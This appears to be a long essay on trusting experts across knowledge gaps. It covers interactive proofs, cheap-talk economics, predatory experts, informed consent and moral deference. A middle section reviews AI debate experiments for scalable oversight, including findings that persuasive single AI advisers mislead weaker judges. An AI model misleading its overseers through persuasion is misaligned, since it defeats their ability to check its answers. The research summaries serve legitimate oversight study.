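A prover who lied about the total has to send a false formula in the first round. Two different formulas of this kind have the same value at only a few points, so his formula will almost certainly give the wrong value at the random number, and he will have to defend another falsehood. If the formulas contain no power higher than *x*³, and the verifier uses remainders after division by a prime just over a billion, the chance that a lie goes undetected through all 100 rounds is less than one in three million.

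Most expert claims don't fit this format. The verifier needs an exact statement of the claim and a final step she can check alone. The claim "The operation will help this patient" is based on scans, clinical trials and the surgeon's experience, and no formula connects them to the outcome. The format also assumes a prover who never makes honest mistakes. A surgeon who reads X-rays correctly 90% of the time would get 20 right in a row only 12% of the time.

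A hospital could adapt the test by giving the surgeon 20 old X-rays from patients whose knees other surgeons later opened, and asking whether the cartilage had worn away in each. Suppose half the knees had worn cartilage and the pass mark is 15. A bluffer who guesses will pass about 2% of the time, and a surgeon who is right 90% of the time will pass about 99% of the time. Someone at the hospital has to know the right answers, so this is a weaker achievement than the colour-blind man's. The test also measures only the surgeon's general skill, so it can't show that he is right about this patient's knee.

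### Hearing two experts argue

When a claim is too messy for a formal test, the subject can ask another expert to look for mistakes in it. Goldman suggested using a debate to judge who knows more. Researchers have also tested whether hearing a debate helps a less informed judge reach the right answer. Much of this work uses AI systems as the experts, because in 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Using AI systems also lets researchers choose which side each expert argues.

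In the usual experiment, the judge chooses between two answers. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers. In a *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for one of them, and the judge can ask questions.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) gave the advisers a text that the judge couldn't read. Debate produced more accurate judgements than a single adviser, although the debates were 68% as long and used 61% as much evidence from the text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also hid the text from the judge, but used AI systems as the advisers. People judging debates between the most persuasive advisers were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they heard no arguments. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.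 A persuasive adviser can mislead the judge when there is no opponent to quote passages that the adviser would have to deal with.

These experiments mainly created an information gap, which an adviser can close by quoting the right passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where weaker AI judges also faced a skill gap. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned a side to argue. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy, though less than in earlier research.

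The random assignment makes the single adviser look worse than most real ones. If an adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes him will be right half the time. Surgeons don't choose their recommendations at random, so a patient who always believed a surgeon who was right 90% of the time would also be right 90% of the time. Showing that debate beats a randomly assigned advocate therefore doesn't show that it beats deferring to an honest expert.

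*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. A strong AI system gave the answer it thought was right and defended it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic said whether it agreed with the answer before the judge decided. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The last column of the table shows how many points the critic added to the judge's score, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

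| Adviser and judge | Problems the adviser solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

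The changes in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since it was almost the same in the third row, where the critic helped, as in the fourth, where it didn't. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did much less checking of its own once the critic had spoken. It summarised the objection as testimony instead of verifying it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues say they can't fully separate these two conditions from differences in overall ability.

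Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers, which happened 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This suggests that a patient could get most of the benefit of a debate by asking a second surgeon for one specific objection to the first surgeon's advice and checking it as well as she can.

Debate also works less well as the gap grows. Elasky and colleagues report that Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four games in which a weaker AI system tries to oversee a stronger one. Debate worked best at a given difference in strength, but the weaker system succeeded less often in all four games as the stronger one improved.

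Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges in five experiments with 507 participants. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Judges chose between two statements on a narrower point, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser assigned to one side replaced the debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

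The real gain from debate is smaller than the raw increase in accuracy, because people started at 41.3% and guessing between two statements the second time would have raised that to about 50%. Panels of judges that combined weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance.

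Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned more than the answer to the question debated. After a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, for example, they asked about an accident in 2000 that the debate had not mentioned. Accuracy on such related questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They think this shows that the benefit carried over, but their statistical test does not support this. It is therefore unclear whether the debates gave people any of the understanding that Jäger wants from an authority.

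The advisers could also try to settle their disagreement before the judge hears them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model, that this gives better results than debate when the judge is much weaker than the advisers and both advisers are reasonably well calibrated. In a debate, the judge always has to choose between two answers, and a judge with no relevant ability can only guess. Advisers who talk to each other first may agree on the right answer.

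Suppose two surgeons disagree about a patient's knee and she can't tell who is right. If she listens to them argue and then guesses, she has a 50% chance of being right. If they first discuss her case, agree 80% of the time, and are right in 85% of those agreements, her chance rises to 78%, assuming she guesses when they still disagree. But she may never hear the surgeons' objections to each other's views, so she has less opportunity to understand the answer. She also has to trust them not to agree just to avoid an argument.

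### Educating a jury or asking for its trust

Courts have to choose between explanation and deference whenever an expert gives evidence to a jury. In *The Common Law Theory of Experts* (1993), Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller asked whether the expert should educate the jurors so that they can reason about the evidence themselves, or whether the jurors should defer to the expert's conclusion. They favoured education, because jurors who defer on a decisive point let a witness decide it.

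Educating people is harder in a courtroom than in a school. An expert may have a day to explain something that took years to learn, and jurors usually have to rely on lawyers to ask the questions. Because of the easiness effect, an expert who explains things simply may also leave jurors too confident that they can judge the evidence.

US federal courts allow both approaches. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets an expert give an opinion or testify in some other way. The committee that drafted the rule explained that an expert can describe the relevant scientific principles and leave the jurors to apply them to the facts. Rule 705 lets an expert state an opinion without first giving the facts behind it, although the other side can ask for those facts in cross-examination.

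The judge decides whether to admit an expert's testimony before the jury hears it. Since an amendment in December 2023, Rule 702 has explicitly required the side calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four requirements. The expert's knowledge must help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. The testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data and come from reliable methods, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

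According to the committee's note on the amendment, jurors may lack the specialised knowledge to tell whether an expert's conclusions go beyond what the expert's methods can support. Under the rule, the judge therefore checks this first, although most judges have no scientific training either. If the judge admits the opinion, the jurors may still reject it.

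## When the authority's interests differ from the subject's

After her operation, a patient asks a physiotherapist how many weeks of treatment she needs, because he knows and she doesn't. But his clinic pays him by the week, and she probably wouldn't notice if he added a few weeks. The knowledge gap that gives her a reason to trust him also lets him mislead her. Goldman included evidence of such interests among his ways to choose between experts. Economists have studied how useful a biased adviser is to someone who knows about the bias.

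### Why a biased adviser has to be vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this *cheap talk* because the message doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver can't check it.

Suppose the patient needs between 0 and 20 weeks of treatment and, as far as she knows, every length is equally likely. In a version of the model that MIT OpenCourseWare teaches, a patient who needs treatment of length θ and gets length *a* has a loss of (*a* − θ)². The physiotherapist's loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is his bias. If 20 weeks counts as 1, a bias of 0.1 means he always wants her to have two weeks more than she needs.

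He can't credibly tell her the exact number. If she believed him, he would add two weeks. If she expected this and subtracted two, he would add four, and so on.

But she can believe him if he tells her only whether she needs a short course, meaning less than 6 weeks, or a long one. She will then choose the middle of that range, 3 weeks or 13. If she needs 5 weeks, he would like her to have 7. Seven is closer to 3 than to 13, so he truthfully tells her "short". If she needs exactly 6 weeks, he would like her to have 8, which is equally far from both. The dividing line has to be at 6 weeks, because if it were anywhere else, he would gain by lying about patients close to it.

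Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, the sender always reports only which interval the truth lies in. (In an equilibrium, neither party would gain by behaving differently, given what the other does.) *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected part of the proof and confirmed the theorem. In the physiotherapist's case, each interval has to be longer than the one before it by 4*b*, or eight weeks, so at most two fit. If his bias were one week, three would fit. If it were five weeks or more, he would always tell her "long" and she would learn nothing.

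### Handing over the decision

The patient could also let the physiotherapist decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared this option with asking for advice. If the physiotherapist decides, she always gets two weeks too many, and her expected loss is *b*², or 0.010. If she ignores him and chooses 10 weeks, her expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If she asks his advice and then decides, her expected loss is at best 0.3³/12 + 0.7³/12, or about 0.031, because 30% of the range counts as short and 70% as long.

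| Physiotherapist's bias | Intervals he can distinguish for her | Loss if she asks for advice | Loss if he decides | Loss if she decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.083 |
| 2 weeks | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 4 weeks | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 5.5 weeks | 1 | 0.083 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| 7 weeks | 1 | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.083 |

With *N* intervals, the expected loss from talking is

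1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

If there are at least two intervals, the second term alone is at least *b*², so handing over the decision is better than talking whenever talking is informative. She loses more from the physiotherapist's vagueness than she would from his bias. Handing over is also better than deciding alone as long as *b*² is below 1/12, which means *b* is below about 0.29, or 5.8 weeks. Dessein shows more generally that handing over is better than talking if the conflict of interest isn't too large compared with the decision maker's uncertainty.

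A wider knowledge gap therefore justifies tolerating more bias. Suppose the patient has read enough to know that she needs between 7 and 13 weeks. The limit is now 0.29 of a six-week range, or 1.7 weeks, so she should ignore the physiotherapist with the two-week bias and choose 10 weeks herself. His knowledge and bias haven't changed, but she has less to gain from his advice. The argument assumes that his bias stays the same as the gap widens. In practice, an adviser who sees that a client knows nothing may be tempted to ask for more.

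Handing the decision to the expert works only if the patient doesn't correct it afterwards. When he chooses 9 weeks, she can work out that she needs 7. But if she then subtracted two weeks, he would start adding more, and they would be back to communicating only vaguely. So the result is a reason to let a slightly biased expert decide, but not to believe what he tells her. It therefore supports preemption, which is about belief, less than it first seems to.

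A patient who naively trusted the physiotherapist's advice would do as well as one who let him decide. He would recommend two weeks too many, and she would follow his recommendation. Her loss would be 0.010, compared with 0.031 for a patient who recognized his bias. If his bias were seven weeks, the naive patient would do worse than someone who never asked him. Ottaviani's *The Economics of Advice* (2000) studied this kind of uncertainty about how sophisticated an investor is, with a view to regulating financial advisers.

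The patient can protect herself by setting a limit in advance. With a two-week bias, the best limit is 18 weeks, which lowers her loss from 0.010 to about 0.009. With a seven-week bias, the best limit is 13 weeks, which lowers her loss from 0.123 to 0.065, so she again does better than by deciding alone. Dessein found that a veto, by contrast, usually makes the decision maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An adviser who faces a veto may distort his proposals to get her to accept them, whereas under a limit he already knows what he may choose.

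### Claims the adviser can prove

The comparison changes if the patient can check what the physiotherapist tells her. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of *verifiable disclosure*, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in 1981. In these models, advisers can withhold information but can't lie.

Suppose a strength test shows exactly how many weeks of treatment the patient needs, and anyone can read the result. A physiotherapist whose test showed 20 weeks would be glad to show it, so if he shows nothing, the patient can infer that the result was lower. A physiotherapist whose test showed 19 weeks would then also want to show it, and the same reasoning applies to each lower result. He therefore shows the result whatever it is, the patient gets exactly the treatment she needs, and talking is better than handing him the decision.

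This works only if the patient can read the result. If it is a scan only a specialist can interpret, the physiotherapist's description of it is cheap talk again. She also has to know that he has a result. Suppose only half of all physiotherapists have run the test, the others know no more than she does, and she can't tell which kind she is dealing with. If he stays silent, she should choose 9.6 weeks. A physiotherapist who has a result of 7 weeks and would like her to have 9 will therefore hide it, as he will any result between 5.6 and 9.6 weeks.

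A rival could stop him. For example, a doctor who worked for the patient's insurer and wanted her to have less treatment would gladly show her the 7-week result. In the debate experiments, opponents similarly quoted passages that the other side had left out.

But adding advisers doesn't always help the decision maker, even if they disagree about what she should do. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that extra advisers can make her worse off when it costs something to disclose information. Suppose a surgeon would have to pay for a scan to prove that a knee is worse than it looks. He has less reason to pay if he expects another adviser's evidence to move the patient towards the truth anyway. If advisers instead have to pay to hide information, adding more of them helps the decision maker, because each has less reason to pay for creating a false impression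 that he expects others to correct.

Even if no adviser can prove anything, the patient may learn from advice that goes against the adviser's interests. The economist Le Quement notes that some experts recommend whatever is most profitable while many others are honest, and that people consult one expert after another, hoping to find an honest one.

Suppose half of all patients with sore knees need an operation. Seven surgeons in ten are honest and always right, and the other three always recommend operating because it is profitable. A patient whose surgeon advises against the operation doesn't need a second opinion, because only an honest surgeon would give that advice. If the first surgeon recommends the operation, the chance that she needs it is 77%. If a second, independent surgeon agrees, the chance rises to 92%. She can reason this way without knowing anything about knees, as long as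 she knows which recommendation is profitable.

### Repeated dealings, penalties and less informed advisers

The hope of future business gives an adviser a reason to be honest only if the client might catch him cheating. Suppose a physiotherapist can earn £200 by recommending unnecessary sessions, and a loyal patient is worth £1,000 to him in future. He loses by cheating if there is more than a 20% chance that she will find out and leave. This risk is much greater for a mechanic who falsely claims to have fixed an air conditioner than for a surgeon who recommends an unnecessary operation, because the patient never sees how her knee would have done without it. Concern for reputation can also make honest advisers less frank. A surgeon afraid of looking greedy may hesitate to recommend an operation the patient needs.

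Penalties can work even if the patient never learns the truth, because an inspector or a court can judge the advice for her. They can also work even if the adviser still exaggerates. Suppose the physiotherapist dislikes the penalty for exaggerating by a given number of weeks exactly as much as he dislikes the treatment being that many weeks from what he wants. If the patient subtracts two weeks from whatever he tells her, he would have to exaggerate by four weeks to get his way, but the penalty makes two weeks his best compromise, so her correction is exactly right. Without a penalty, he would exaggerate by four weeks and she could no longer rely on subtracting two. Kartik has shown that costs of lying can make talk more informative and more attractive relative to handing over the decision. Penalties require someone who can recognise an exaggeration, so they are least useful in fields where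 even the inspectors can't agree on the right answer.

Sometimes the patient does better if the adviser knows less. *Informational control and organizational design* shows that Dessein's result reverses once the decision maker can limit the precision of the expert's information. Suppose the physiotherapist's test shows only which quarter of the range she is in: 0 to 5 weeks, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, or 15 to 20. If it shows 5 to 10, he expects her to need 7.5 weeks and would like her to have 9.5. He tells the truth, because that gets her 7.5 weeks, which is closer to 9.5 than the 12.5 she would get if he reported the next quarter up. She can believe him because the coarser test removes the option of exaggerating slightly. Her expected loss is about 0.005, half of what it would be if she let a perfectly informed physiotherapist decide.

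### When the subject doesn't know the bias

So far we have assumed that the patient knows how biased the physiotherapist is, but real patients seldom do. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that Dessein's main result depends on this assumption. If the decision maker is unsure of the size or direction of the conflict, talking may be better than handing over the decision.

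Suppose nine physiotherapists in ten want exactly what the patient needs, and the tenth wants her to have 20 weeks more. The average bias is still two weeks. But if she lets one of them, chosen at random, decide, her expected loss is 0.100, which is ten times as large as with a known bias of two weeks and larger than if she decided alone. Because losses are squared, one large bias does far more harm than many small ones with the same average.

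If she keeps the decision, she can follow any recommendation up to about 15 weeks and treat anything higher as 15. An honest physiotherapist then has no reason to lie, and a greedy one gets 15 weeks at most. Her expected loss is only 0.019. She could do just as well by letting the physiotherapist decide, up to a limit of 15 weeks. When a few advisers may be very bad, most of her protection comes from limiting what any adviser can do.

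Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested a related situation in the laboratory. A manager had to choose one of three projects, and only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, they preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's best project was the worker's worst. The manager could listen to the worker and then choose, or let the worker choose from all or some of the projects. If managers delegated and workers were selfish, managers would earn most by allowing all three projects when the chance that they and the worker preferred the same one was above 70%. They would earn most by ruling out one project when that chance was between about 52% and 70%, and by allowing only one when it was lower.

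As the theory predicts, managers who delegated allowed fewer projects when conflict was more likely. But whether managers chose to delegate or listen was not clearly related to the likelihood of conflict, and they often kept control. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when interests conflicted. Their messages were more informative than the simplest equilibria predict, perhaps because a few managers took them at face value, which gave even selfish workers a reason to keep their messages meaningful.

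This is encouraging for people who ask advice from someone whose interests are mostly similar to theirs, but less so for anyone worried about cases where those interests differ, because the workers became unreliable just when managers needed protection.

### Predatory experts

The models treat a bias as a difference over how much of something the subject should have, but some experts want something the subject would never agree to. Larry Nassar was a physician and the national medical coordinator for USA Gymnastics. As Jäger recounts, he sexually abused at least 265 girls and young women in this and other roles. He presented much of the abuse as medical treatment.

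In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey argues against preemption, the view that an authority's word replaces the subject's own reasons. Her counterexamples are *predatory experts*, who use their authority to abuse those who trust it. Suppose a doctor touches a patient in a way that alarms her and tells her that it is standard practice. Whether a procedure is standard is a medical question, so if his word replaces her own reasons on such questions, it seems that she has to believe him and conclude that he isn't assaulting her.

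Jäger's answer to the problem of racist leaders doesn't help with Nassar's case, because Nassar did know more than his patients. Jäger's fullest definition of authority would exclude a predator because he isn't prepared to help the subject, but the patient can't tell that while he is pretending to help her.

Hexsel gives two replies to Lackey in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. The first is that a patient has to adopt only the doctor's actual beliefs, and the predatory doctor doesn't believe the procedure is standard. Hexsel admits that this may look like a technicality, since the patient can't read the doctor's mind. His second reply is that if the abuse began before the doctor offered his explanation, the patient already has good reason to think he is lying.

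His second reply is that the doctor would tell her the procedure was standard whether he was honest or a predator. The doctor's statement is therefore no evidence against assault, and she can see this without any medical knowledge.

The second reply is sound, but it applies just as well to honest doctors. A doctor's word alone could never reassure a patient that an examination was proper, so she would have to rely on her reasons for trusting him and on what she noticed during the examination. Some of what she noticed, such as the fact that no other doctor has ever examined a sore back this way, is evidence about medical practice. On Grundmann's view, she couldn't use that evidence to show that the doctor is lying, because his word has cancelled it. She may also have independent signs that he is lying, but Hexsel is too quick to assume, in the first reply, that all her reasons for alarm are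 of this kind.

Grundmann's version leaves the patient some evidence. She can recognise a sexual remark or a locked door without medical training, and she can ask other doctors, although they may be colleagues who trust her doctor. A young gymnast whose only doctor is the team's doctor may have none of these checks. Grundmann's concession about isolated communities would then apply to her, with very serious consequences.

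On the total evidence view, the patient's alarm would count directly against the doctor's word. This is an advantage, but it may not be enough if she has learned to give his word almost all the weight. Jäger thinks such cases support Coady's argument that selective mistrust of authorities is often wiser than trust.

Some protections, like the limit on weeks of treatment, don't depend on what the patient believes. A clinic can require that a second adult who doesn't answer to the doctor be in the room. A patient can also refuse a procedure even if she believes it is standard, because a doctor's authority on what to believe about medicine doesn't give him the right to decide what happens to her body.

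## When the subject is owed reasons whatever the gap

A surgeon may be right that a patient needs a new knee, and she may have good reason to believe him. If he books the operation and refuses to say why, she can still complain that he owed her an explanation, however much more he knows than she does. She can make this complaint without thinking that he has made a mistake or that talking to her would have improved his judgement.

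### Authorities that have to answer

In *On the pluralist critique of authority*, Fives describes the "moral problem of authority" as the question of how an obligation to defer can be compatible with freedom and rationality. Philosophical anarchists say it can't be, and that people can do without authority.

A less drastic answer is to distinguish two kinds of authority. A *deference authority* expects people to accept its judgement without hearing the reasons, while a *dialogic authority* has to give its reasons when asked. Supporters of the distinction say that people keep more autonomy under a dialogic authority and can hold it to account, which is difficult or impossible with a deference authority. They also think the distinction fits the experience of people who try to stay independent while living under authority.

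This distinction doesn't depend on the size of the knowledge gap. Two surgeons can have the same knowledge advantage over a patient, and one may accept a duty to answer her questions while the other doesn't.

A knowledge gap can make it sensible to defer without giving the person who knows more a right to insist on it. In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams discusses strangers who order smokers in the street to stop. The strangers may well be right, but smokers often reply, "Just who do you think you are?" Adams explains that someone who gives an order claims both to know better what the other person has reason to do and to be the one who gets to decide. A lung specialist's knowledge could justify the first claim to any smoker, but not the second.

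Adams also gives a reason to doubt that authorities always owe explanations. A parent who sends a child to bed may answer "Because I told you to" when the child asks why. If people obeyed only the orders they judged good, there would be little point in having authorities. But an authority can owe people reasons without having to convince them before they obey. A police officer directing traffic can't explain each signal. A driver can obey now and ask later why the road was closed, and the officer's superiors can discipline the officer if there was no good reason.

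Governments may owe explanations because of where their power comes from. According to *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), people who hold power have authority to govern only if those under that power authorise it through democratic processes, even if they use it well and for good ends. Without this authorisation, their power undermines their subjects' equality with them and their subjects' ability to govern themselves together. A committee of experts that always chose the best policy would still need to be authorised in this way.

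If voters need explanations to decide whom to keep in power, they need them no matter how much more the government knows. This argument implies that the government owes reasons to the public as a whole, but it doesn't show that an official owes each citizen a personal answer.

### When the subject can't judge the answer

A right to an explanation may not let a patient hold her surgeon to account. She can notice if he ignores her question or contradicts himself, but probably not if he misreads her X-ray.

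If a surgeon has to put his reasons in writing, other people can check them, which they can't do if he gives them only in a private conversation. Suppose one patient in ten shows the surgeon's reasons to a second surgeon, who recognises an unjustified operation four times out of five. Each unjustified recommendation then has an 8% chance of exposure. If the first surgeon earns an extra £1,000 from such an operation, he will lose money on average if exposure costs him more than £12,500. This deterrent also makes the nine in ten patients who never ask anyone safer.

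Some democratic theorists use a similar idea to explain how citizens can reasonably suspend judgement about most of what officials decide. Citizens don't have to monitor every decision themselves if somebody could challenge it and the officials would have to answer in public.

The claim about accountability therefore holds even when the gap between an authority and its subject is wide, but only if someone else can judge the answers and has no interest in protecting the authority. If nobody can judge them, a right to ask questions gives people little control. It could even do harm, since a simple explanation can make them too confident that they have checked the decision.

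### What the patient knows and the doctor doesn't

In medicine, the knowledge gap usually runs both ways, because the patient knows things about her own life that the doctor doesn't. Popowicz's account of a doctor's authority leaves room for this. He thinks the doctor mainly has authority over how to reason about a medical question, including which considerations are good reasons and what the evidence shows. A patient can simply take the doctor's word if she only wants an answer, or she can bring her own evidence and preferences and ask the doctor how to take them into account.

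Preferences matter because medical facts alone rarely settle what someone should do. Suppose surgery brings lasting relief to 80% of patients like the one with the painful knee and causes a serious complication in 5%. Physiotherapy brings relief to 50% and has no serious risks. Surgery therefore adds 30 percentage points to her chance of relief and 5 points to her risk of a complication. It is the better choice only if a complication would be less than six times as bad for her as relief would be good.

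The surgeon can calculate that the threshold is six, but only the patient can say whether she is above or below it. A more skilled surgeon would know the percentages more precisely but would still have to ask her.

This is a strong argument for dialogue, but it doesn't settle who should decide. The surgeon could give her the percentages and let her choose, or she could tell him how much she fears a complication and let him choose. If they were honest and understood each other perfectly, either method would lead to the same treatment. The usual reason for leaving the decision to her is that it is her body.

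*Informed consent* gives legal force to that reason. It requires a doctor to tell a patient what a treatment involves and get her agreement before going ahead. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered how much a doctor has to tell a patient. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her. The obstetrician thought that serious harm to the baby was very unlikely, and that if she warned women like Montgomery they would ask for caesareans, which she believed weren't in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities.

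The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. The judges made exceptions for emergencies and for cases where disclosure would seriously harm the patient's health. They also said that the doctor's advisory role involves dialogue, and that bombarding a patient with technical information doesn't fulfil it.

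The obstetrician knew far more about childbirth than Montgomery did, but medical knowledge can't show how much a small chance of disaster should matter to somebody. Montgomery could have taken the 9–10% figure on trust and then decided what to do. Informed consent allows a patient to refuse treatment without giving her a reason to disbelieve the doctor, so it is compatible with complete deference about the medical facts.

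### Decision aids

Consent can be little more than a signature at the end of a conversation. In *shared decision-making*, the doctor and patient compare the options together. The doctor explains the likely results, and the patient explains what matters to her. Decision aids are meant to make this easier. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* describes them as pamphlets or videos that set out the options, with their benefits and harms, and help people work out which features matter most to them. They supplement a consultation rather than replace it.

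The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, and nine of the trials were about joint replacement.

| Outcome | Result with a decision aid, compared with usual care | Trials | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, on a 100-point scale | 11.9 points higher | 107 | 25,492 |
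| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | 7,796 |
| Choice in line with informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | 9,377 |
| Clinician controlled the decision | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | 4,348 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 | 3,707 |

The third row implies that if 40 patients in 100 would normally make a choice that fits their values, about 70 would with an aid. The reviewers had moderate confidence in that result and high confidence in the others. Using an aid before the consultation didn't change its length, while using one during it added about a minute and a half.

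Patients who gain twelve points on a knowledge test are still far less skilled than their doctors, so the results suggest that people can contribute usefully to a decision while most of the gap remains. But none of these outcomes measures whether patients ended up healthier. In many of the trials, usual care meant general information or nothing extra, so the review can't show that an aid is better than a long talk with a good doctor.

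The fourth row may not be an improvement for everyone, since some patients want the clinician to decide. A patient who hears the options and then leaves the choice to her surgeon has still received the explanation he owed her.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Officials can also lack knowledge that ordinary people have. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. Rain had carried radioactive caesium onto the hills where their sheep grazed. In June the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep, and told farmers to expect the restrictions to last about three weeks. Scientists had based this forecast on clay soils, which hold on to caesium. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, the grass kept absorbing it and the sheep kept eating it. Restrictions remained on some farms for decades.

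The scientists also made mistakes about farming. To test whether a mineral would reduce contamination, they spread it on plots of land and fenced sheep in. Farmers warned them that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition in pens. The scientists went ahead and later had to abandon the experiment for that reason. Another expert suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers said sheep like theirs wouldn't eat.

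A conversation would have prevented the mistakes about pens and straw. It might not have prevented the mistake about caesium, because a farmer can say that his land is peat without knowing what peat does to caesium. The farmers also couldn't measure radiation in their sheep, so they had to rely on the scientists about whether the meat was safe. The case therefore supports listening to people with local knowledge before deciding, but it doesn't show that the farmers should have set aside the scientists' measurements.

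Wynne found that the experience damaged the farmers' trust in the scientists, who had presented their forecasts with too much certainty. The farmers' trust might have survived a wrong forecast better if the scientists had admitted they didn't know how long the problem would last. The farmers could see that the officials knew little about hill farming, which gave them some reason to doubt claims about radiation that they couldn't check.

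### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Most people see nothing wrong with believing a geographer who says that Saguenay is in Quebec, but many are uneasy about someone whose only reason for believing that eating meat is wrong is that a friend said so. The unease can remain even if the friend is the better judge of moral questions.

Perhaps the friend isn't a better judge. Palmira uses this idea in *Expert Deference About The Epistemic and Its Metaepistemological Significance* to explain similar unease about judgements of knowledge and rationality. Ann, John and Joanie are the only people in a room, but Joanie believes there are five. John asks Ann whether Joanie's belief is knowledge, and accepts her answer that it isn't. It seems odd that he had to ask, since he can see everything Ann can. Palmira argues that it isn't rational to defer completely to an equal, and that John has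 failed to notice that Ann is only his equal on this question.

Deference stops seeming odd if there is a real gap. In another of Palmira's examples, John dislikes his colleague George and asks Ann, who has no strong feelings about him, whether to believe what George says about a new coffee machine. John has good reason to ask, because his dislike may be distorting his judgement.

If moral deference is odd for the same reason, people needn't worry about deferring to someone who knows better. That fits Nguyen's example of a teacher who asks a more perceptive friend whether to report a student for plagiarism. But some people would still be uneasy if the teacher deferred on every moral question, so equality can't be the whole explanation.

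The philosopher Alison Hills gives an explanation that doesn't depend on the size of the gap. She thinks a person can gain moral knowledge from being told something, but can't gain moral understanding that way. Someone who gives up meat because a friend said it was wrong may not know why it's wrong, or whether she should give up eggs too. Hills also thinks a person needs moral understanding to act for the reasons that make an action right, and that her action lacks moral worth without it.

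Defenders of moral deference reply that other people's interests matter more. David Enoch argues that someone who can lower her risk of wronging others by deferring to a better judge has a moral reason to do so. If she is right about moral questions 70% of the time and her friend 90%, her friend will be right in 79% of their disagreements, as the surgeon was in disagreements with his patient. If her friend thinks an action would wrong somebody, it would be self-centred of her to go ahead just to act on an opinion she had reached herself.

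Enoch seems right that if she has to act tonight, she should follow her friend's advice. She can ask for the reasons tomorrow. Hills gives her a good reason to ask, and to ask before she acts if there is time. But the value of understanding doesn't justify acting on a judgement she knows is probably wrong.

### Deliberating together

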